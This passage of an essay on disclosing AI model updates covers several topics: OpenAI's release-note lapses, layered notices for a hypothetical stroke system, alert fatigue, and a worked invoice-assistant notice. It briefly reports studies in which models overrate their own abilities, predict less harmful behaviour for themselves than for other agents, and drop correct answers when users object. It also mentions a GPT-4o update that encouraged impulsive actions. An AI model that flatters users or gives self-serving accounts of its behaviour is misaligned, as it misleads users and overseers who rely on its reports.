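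There have also been lapses. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The notes have no entry for that version's release less than a week earlier. The cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January 2026 are a clearer case. The notes don't mention any of them until 4 February, although only the cut to the Extended setting was accidental. In May 2025, OpenAI had said it would try to announce even subtle changes that "can meaningfully change how people interact with ChatGPT". That seems to include cuts to thinking time, even if thinking time is a setting and not part of the model.

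OpenAI has done less well at disclosing known limitations. In June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could cause odd changes in pitch and, rarely, sounds like adverts or background music. An entry for a new model that month also had a section on limitations. None of the entries from July 2025 to August 2026 did, though some mentioned features that OpenAI was removing.

Release notes can reveal a broken promise only if the company later admits to the change, so there may have been other lapses. Outside monitoring does little to help find them. The four-month study in 2025 found no suspected changes in OpenAI's models, but it tested them through an API, and the promise was about ChatGPT.

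### Why developers say less than they could

A developer may not know how an update has changed the assistant's answers. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but admitted that it couldn't state exactly how the responses differed. It explained that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. This excuse is weaker now that methods like that of Pope and colleagues can find many such differences using few resources, though a developer still can't promise a complete list.

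Security is a better reason for leaving out some details, because a precise description of a filter against misuse would help people get round it. But a developer can usually describe the effect of a safeguard without explaining how it works. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that additional safety monitoring might pause or stop a conversation if the model seemed to have misunderstood its instructions. It did not list the signs that the monitoring looked for, but users could still understand from the warning why their work might stop.

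Companies also want to keep their methods from competitors. Two of the hosts that researchers questioned in 2025, Lambda and Nebius, said they couldn't share details of their changes. Yet Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its apps, and Together AI publishes the precision of its models, so at least some companies can reveal this much and stay in business. Abraham and Bucknall's proposed component trigger would require companies to reveal even less, roughly just the date, the part that changed and the users affected.

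The number of changes is a harder problem, because a full list can make the important ones hard to find. The ChatGPT release notes have sixteen entries for 29 September 2026 alone. The only new model among them, GPT-6.1 Sol, is fifth, below a $500-a-month subscription plan and an update to ChatGPT's website builder.

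## How can people who cannot follow every update be told what matters?

Few people have time to read sixteen release notes in a day, but those who hear nothing about the changes keep relying on what they learned from an older version.

Developers can't count on people to notice changes for themselves. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) studied this in *What Lies Beneath?*, using face recognition software that helps people identify the subjects of historical photographs. In an online experiment, participants searched for matches to eight photographs, each time using a Microsoft model from either 2017 or 2021. Nobody told them which model they had or when it changed, and they had difficulty noticing. The researchers also ran a two-week diary study with ten regular users of a website for American Civil War photographs, who could switch between the two models themselves. These users developed their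 own differing theories about the models. Telling people only that a model is "new" would leave them to guess in the same way.

### Different notices for different readers

Ferrario and Hatherley propose giving each group only the information it can use. They illustrate this with an invented hospital system, so the example isn't evidence that the approach works. The system reads a stroke patient's brain scans and details such as their age and when the symptoms began, then recommends treating them on the spot, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them and checking again later.

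After eight months, new software on the hospital's scanners alters the images, and the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and it changes its recommendation for more borderline cases. The system still meets its approved standard, but the doctors' experience of when to trust it is out of date.

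Ferrario and Hatherley would tell people about the update in three layers:

| Reader | What they get |
|---|---|
| Doctors treating patients | A one-line banner on the screen where they see the recommendation, with a link to a short comparison |
| Managers responsible for the system | A summary of which recommendations changed, for which patients and in which direction |
| Auditors | The full record, with test results, reasons for the update and approval documents |

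The suggested banner includes the sentence "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." A doctor who reads this knows where to be careful, but not whether the system now recommends more transfers or fewer. One with no time to open the link would learn more from "The system now recommends transfer more often for some patients over 75."

The proposal also requires people to acknowledge the notice. Suppose that four days after the update, a doctor who hasn't heard about it keeps a patient under observation instead of arranging a needed transfer, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system met its standard, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the system, but neither can show that this doctor knew about the change. A record of acknowledgement would provide that evidence, although a click on "OK" proves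 only that the notice was on the screen.

### Do people act on notices?

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses more than 150 recommendations into 18 guidelines. Two of them concern updates: developers should limit disruptive changes, and they should tell users when a system gains or changes an ability. The researchers asked 49 design practitioners to look for the guidelines in 20 popular products. One participant described a navigation app that used small labels for important new features and kept pop-ups for those that needed the user's attention.

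*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) later tested the guidelines with written descriptions of imaginary products. In one survey, 90 percent of participants preferred an email program that notified them when it changed how it sorted their messages, but the notification accounted for only about 2 to 4 percent of the variation in how secure, certain and trusting they felt. In another survey, 81 percent preferred a document editor that adapted part of its menu over one that changed the whole menu.

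These results show what people like, but they don't show whether notices work. The participants knew about the notification because the description mentioned it, whereas real users may dismiss it unread. Li and colleagues also found that people trusted a spreadsheet program more when they read that it offered explanations, even though the description didn't include any of those explanations. A notice could likewise make people feel informed without telling them anything useful.

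When Anthropic cut Claude Code's default thinking effort in March 2026, it explained the change in a dialog box. After complaints, it added notices at startup and a control for changing the setting, but most users kept the default.

Anthropic's account doesn't explain why. Some users may have missed the notices, some may not have realised the setting explained their problems, and others may have preferred shorter waits. So the result is weak evidence that the notices failed, but it shows how much depends on the default. A developer should choose the default that would be best if nobody read the notice.

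### What hospitals have learned about too many alerts

Medical software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them about vaccines and tests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 330,000 drug alerts sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19 percent of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts.

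Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. If the extra reminders caused this, adding more could soon reduce the total number accepted. Suppose clinicians accept 25 percent of reminders when they get three per visit. With five, they would accept 25 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 12 percent, and the number accepted per visit would fall from 0.75 to 0.61. But the researchers compared different clinicians and didn't vary the number of reminders, so other differences may explain part of the effect.

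Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Such repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders, and acceptance fell by 10 percent for every 5-percentage-point rise in that share. The evidence on whether people tire of an alert over time is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found no decline in acceptance over time for six new reminders, but they cite a study in which responses to another kind of alert fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

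Sending fewer alerts can help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, 92 percent of which were clinically insignificant. After the centre adopted stricter criteria, alerts fell by 75 percent and staff accepted them more readily.

Unimportant alerts may also make people ignore alerts of other kinds, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. An assistant's developer should therefore not use the same banner to announce a new colour scheme and a new weakness in reading invoices. Update notices are much rarer than medical alerts, so the hospital figures don't apply directly to them. A developer can still easily avoid repeating a notice to someone who has already acted on it.

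### Why release notes fail readers

People who do look for information about an update often find it incomplete. *Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2022) examined 909 reports of problems with release notes on a website where programmers share code. Writers of release notes were more likely to leave something out than to get it wrong, especially when describing breaking changes, which stop existing software from working. Some readers never received a notification, followed a dead link or couldn't find the notes. In other cases, poor layout hid the important information.

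*SmartNote* (2025) presents a program that uses a language model to write personalised release notes. It cites research showing that most release notes list only 6 to 26 percent of the issues that developers had dealt with. A short list can still be good if it contains the right items, but its authors may not know which items to choose. *Exploring Relevant Artifacts of Release Notes* (2022) describes significant differences between what authors and readers consider important, and argues for tailoring notes to their audience.

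Showing people a difference may work better than describing it. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a simple game character that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each update, one group got only a text notice. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side on the same board as before, a random board, or the board where the two versions' scores differed most. Those who saw the board with the largest score difference were best at judging whether the update had helped or harmed, and their advantage was greatest for harmful updates.

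The text-only group couldn't reject an update, so the fairest comparison is among the groups that saw demonstrations. A developer could apply the result by showing the old and new answers to one well-chosen question. Because a striking example may show a rare difference, the notice should also state how often that difference occurs.

### Staff who need to know first

Some people have to prepare before an update reaches users:

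| Who | What they have to do before the release |
|---|---|
| The developer's support staff | Prepare answers and learn which complaints could point to a real fault |
| The developer's sales and training staff | Remove claims and demonstrations that will no longer be true |
| A customer's technical staff | Test any software that reads the assistant's answers |
| A customer's managers | Change instructions and checks, and brief their teams |

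Support staff who know what changed, when and for whom can ask better questions. In March 2026, for example, they could have asked people who complained about Claude Code which effort setting they were using. Anthropic has since opened an X account to explain its product decisions, and it posts the same updates on GitHub. Programmers may well follow those channels, but the same faults also affected office workers using Cowork, who are less likely to look there.

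Each notice needs a named owner at the developer, who decides which groups to tell and records the reasons. Each customer needs a named contact who receives the notice, arranges tests and passes on what colleagues need to know. Both need deputies, since an update may come out while either is on holiday. In the hospital example, the contact would make sure that both the day and night shifts heard about the change.

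A regular digest suits small changes because it collects them in one place and arrives when staff expect it, but it is too slow for urgent ones. If the hospital relied on a weekly digest and updates could come out on any day, there would be a 3 in 7 chance that the next digest came after the doctor's mistake, which happened four days after the update. A material change should therefore trigger an immediate notice.

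### Asking the assistant what it can do

People cannot find out everything that has changed just by asking the assistant. It can often list its tools, because the harness includes them in its instructions, but its description of how well it uses them is much less reliable.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances of success before attempting 1,140 programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. On longer tasks, every Claude Sonnet model in the study became more overconfident as it worked. The study covered models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer ones may judge themselves better, since overconfidence on the short tasks had been falling from one Claude model to the next. In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), slightly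 altering a task changed models' judgments of whether it was feasible in more than 45 percent of cases.

More recent models have a similar problem when they predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on nine sets of tasks. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The researchers compared each model's predictions with what it did, using a correlation in which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

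| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's description of itself | 0.04 |
| The model's description of AI assistants in general | 0.16 |
| The model's description of itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its description of AI assistants in general after seeing those questions | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

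The models seemed to draw on general knowledge about AI assistants rather than any special knowledge of themselves. They were also biased in their own favour. Their estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical AI agent.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour. The model's descriptions of itself then partly reflected how it behaved before the training, which could mislead a user asking about an update.

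*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It reports that models have measurable skill at describing themselves, which training can improve, although even the best models fail some simple questions. The two papers are compatible because this one counts a description as a success if it is accurate, even if the model relied on general knowledge.

A better approach is to let the assistant search the developer's current notes and test results. If a user asks whether it can read handwritten invoices, the assistant can report the latest result with its date and a link. The answer will still omit anything missing from those records.

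### From ten changes to three lines

Suppose a company is about to update an assistant that finance departments use to process invoices. The company includes a change in the user notice only if the change gives users a reason to act differently and they couldn't safely discover it themselves. Its staff also learn about changes they may have to test, explain or fix.

| Change | Users | Staff | Reason for the decision about users |
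|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New model snapshot | No | Yes | The name doesn't tell them what to do |
| 2. Batches of printed invoices matched without error: 81%, up from 62% | Yes | Yes | Some may have stopped trying |
| 3. Handwritten amounts misread: 6%, up from 2% | Yes | Yes | They may trust a wrong amount |
| 4. Can send emails from the user's account | Yes | Yes | The assistant can now act in their name |
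| 5. Answers a third shorter, with warnings kept | No | Yes | They will see this at once and can ask for more |
| 6. New date format in exported tables | No | Yes | Only technical staff have to act |
| 7. Stronger filter against password theft | No | Yes | They don't have to do anything |
| 8. Average wait: 3.8 seconds, down from 4.1 | No | No | Too small to affect their work |
| 9. New server software | No | No | Tests ruled out a material change |
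| 10. Spelling corrected in the system prompt | No | No | Tests ruled out a material change |

The user notice begins with the change that could do the most damage:

- Check handwritten amounts. The assistant now misreads about 6 in 100, up from 2.
- Try printed invoices again. It now matches 81 batches in 100 without error, up from 62.
- The assistant can now send emails from your account, but only after you approve each one.

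The first line of the notice links to an invoice that the old version read correctly and the new one misreads. The notice appears the next time someone uploads an invoice and doesn't return once they acknowledge it.

Staff get a briefing two weeks before the release:

- **Test now:** Software that reads dates from exported tables may fail. A trial version is available.
- **Change your checks:** Someone must compare every handwritten amount with the original invoice.
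- **Decide:** Administrators can switch off email for their whole organisation.
- **Expect questions:** Users who find the answers too short can ask for more detail. Send complaints about blocked password questions to the security team.
- **Contact:** The named owner of the release, or the deputy. Quote the new snapshot's name in any report.

The audit record covers all ten changes. Its entry for handwritten amounts might look like this:

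| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Old and new snapshots, version of the harness, test date |
| Result | 20 errors in 1,000 amounts before, 60 after |
| Comparison | Same amounts for both versions: 52 newly wrong, 12 newly right |
| Decision | Release, because most invoices are printed; put the decline first in the user notice |
| Acknowledgement | 43 of 45 customer contacts; support staff to phone the other two |
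| Owner | Name of the person who approved the release and the notice |
| Follow-up | After two weeks, measure how many handwritten amounts users check |

The number of acknowledgements matters less than whether users check more handwritten amounts after the notice. If they don't, the notice hasn't worked, and the company could instead have the assistant ask them to confirm each handwritten amount.

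Other users would need a different notice. A company that receives only printed invoices could leave out the first line, while one that receives mostly handwritten invoices might want to delay the update.

### Time to adjust

Even a clear notice may not give people enough time to change how they work. Developers can give them more in three ways:

| Method | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
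| Advance notice | Staff can plan and retrain | They can't test a version they don't have |
| Choice of the old version | People can finish work that depends on it | The developer has to maintain two versions, and colleagues may get different answers |
| Transition period with both versions | People can compare them on their own work | Some will wait until the last day |

Advance notice is enough for simple changes, such as removing ChatGPT's older voice modes, which have an obvious replacement. When people have built habits or software around an assistant, they also need to try the new version. A transition period would have let ChatGPT users compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 from the start, and might have reduced the backlash that Rahimzadeh and colleagues found.

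Keeping the old version isn't always safe. In the stroke example, the provider updated the model because the scanners had changed, so a hospital that kept the old model would be using it on images it wasn't trained for. It would be better to brief the doctors before the switch and show them cases where the two versions' recommendations differ. When the old version is dangerous, as with the GPT-4o update that encouraged impulsive actions, the developer should withdraw it immediately and explain why as soon as it can.
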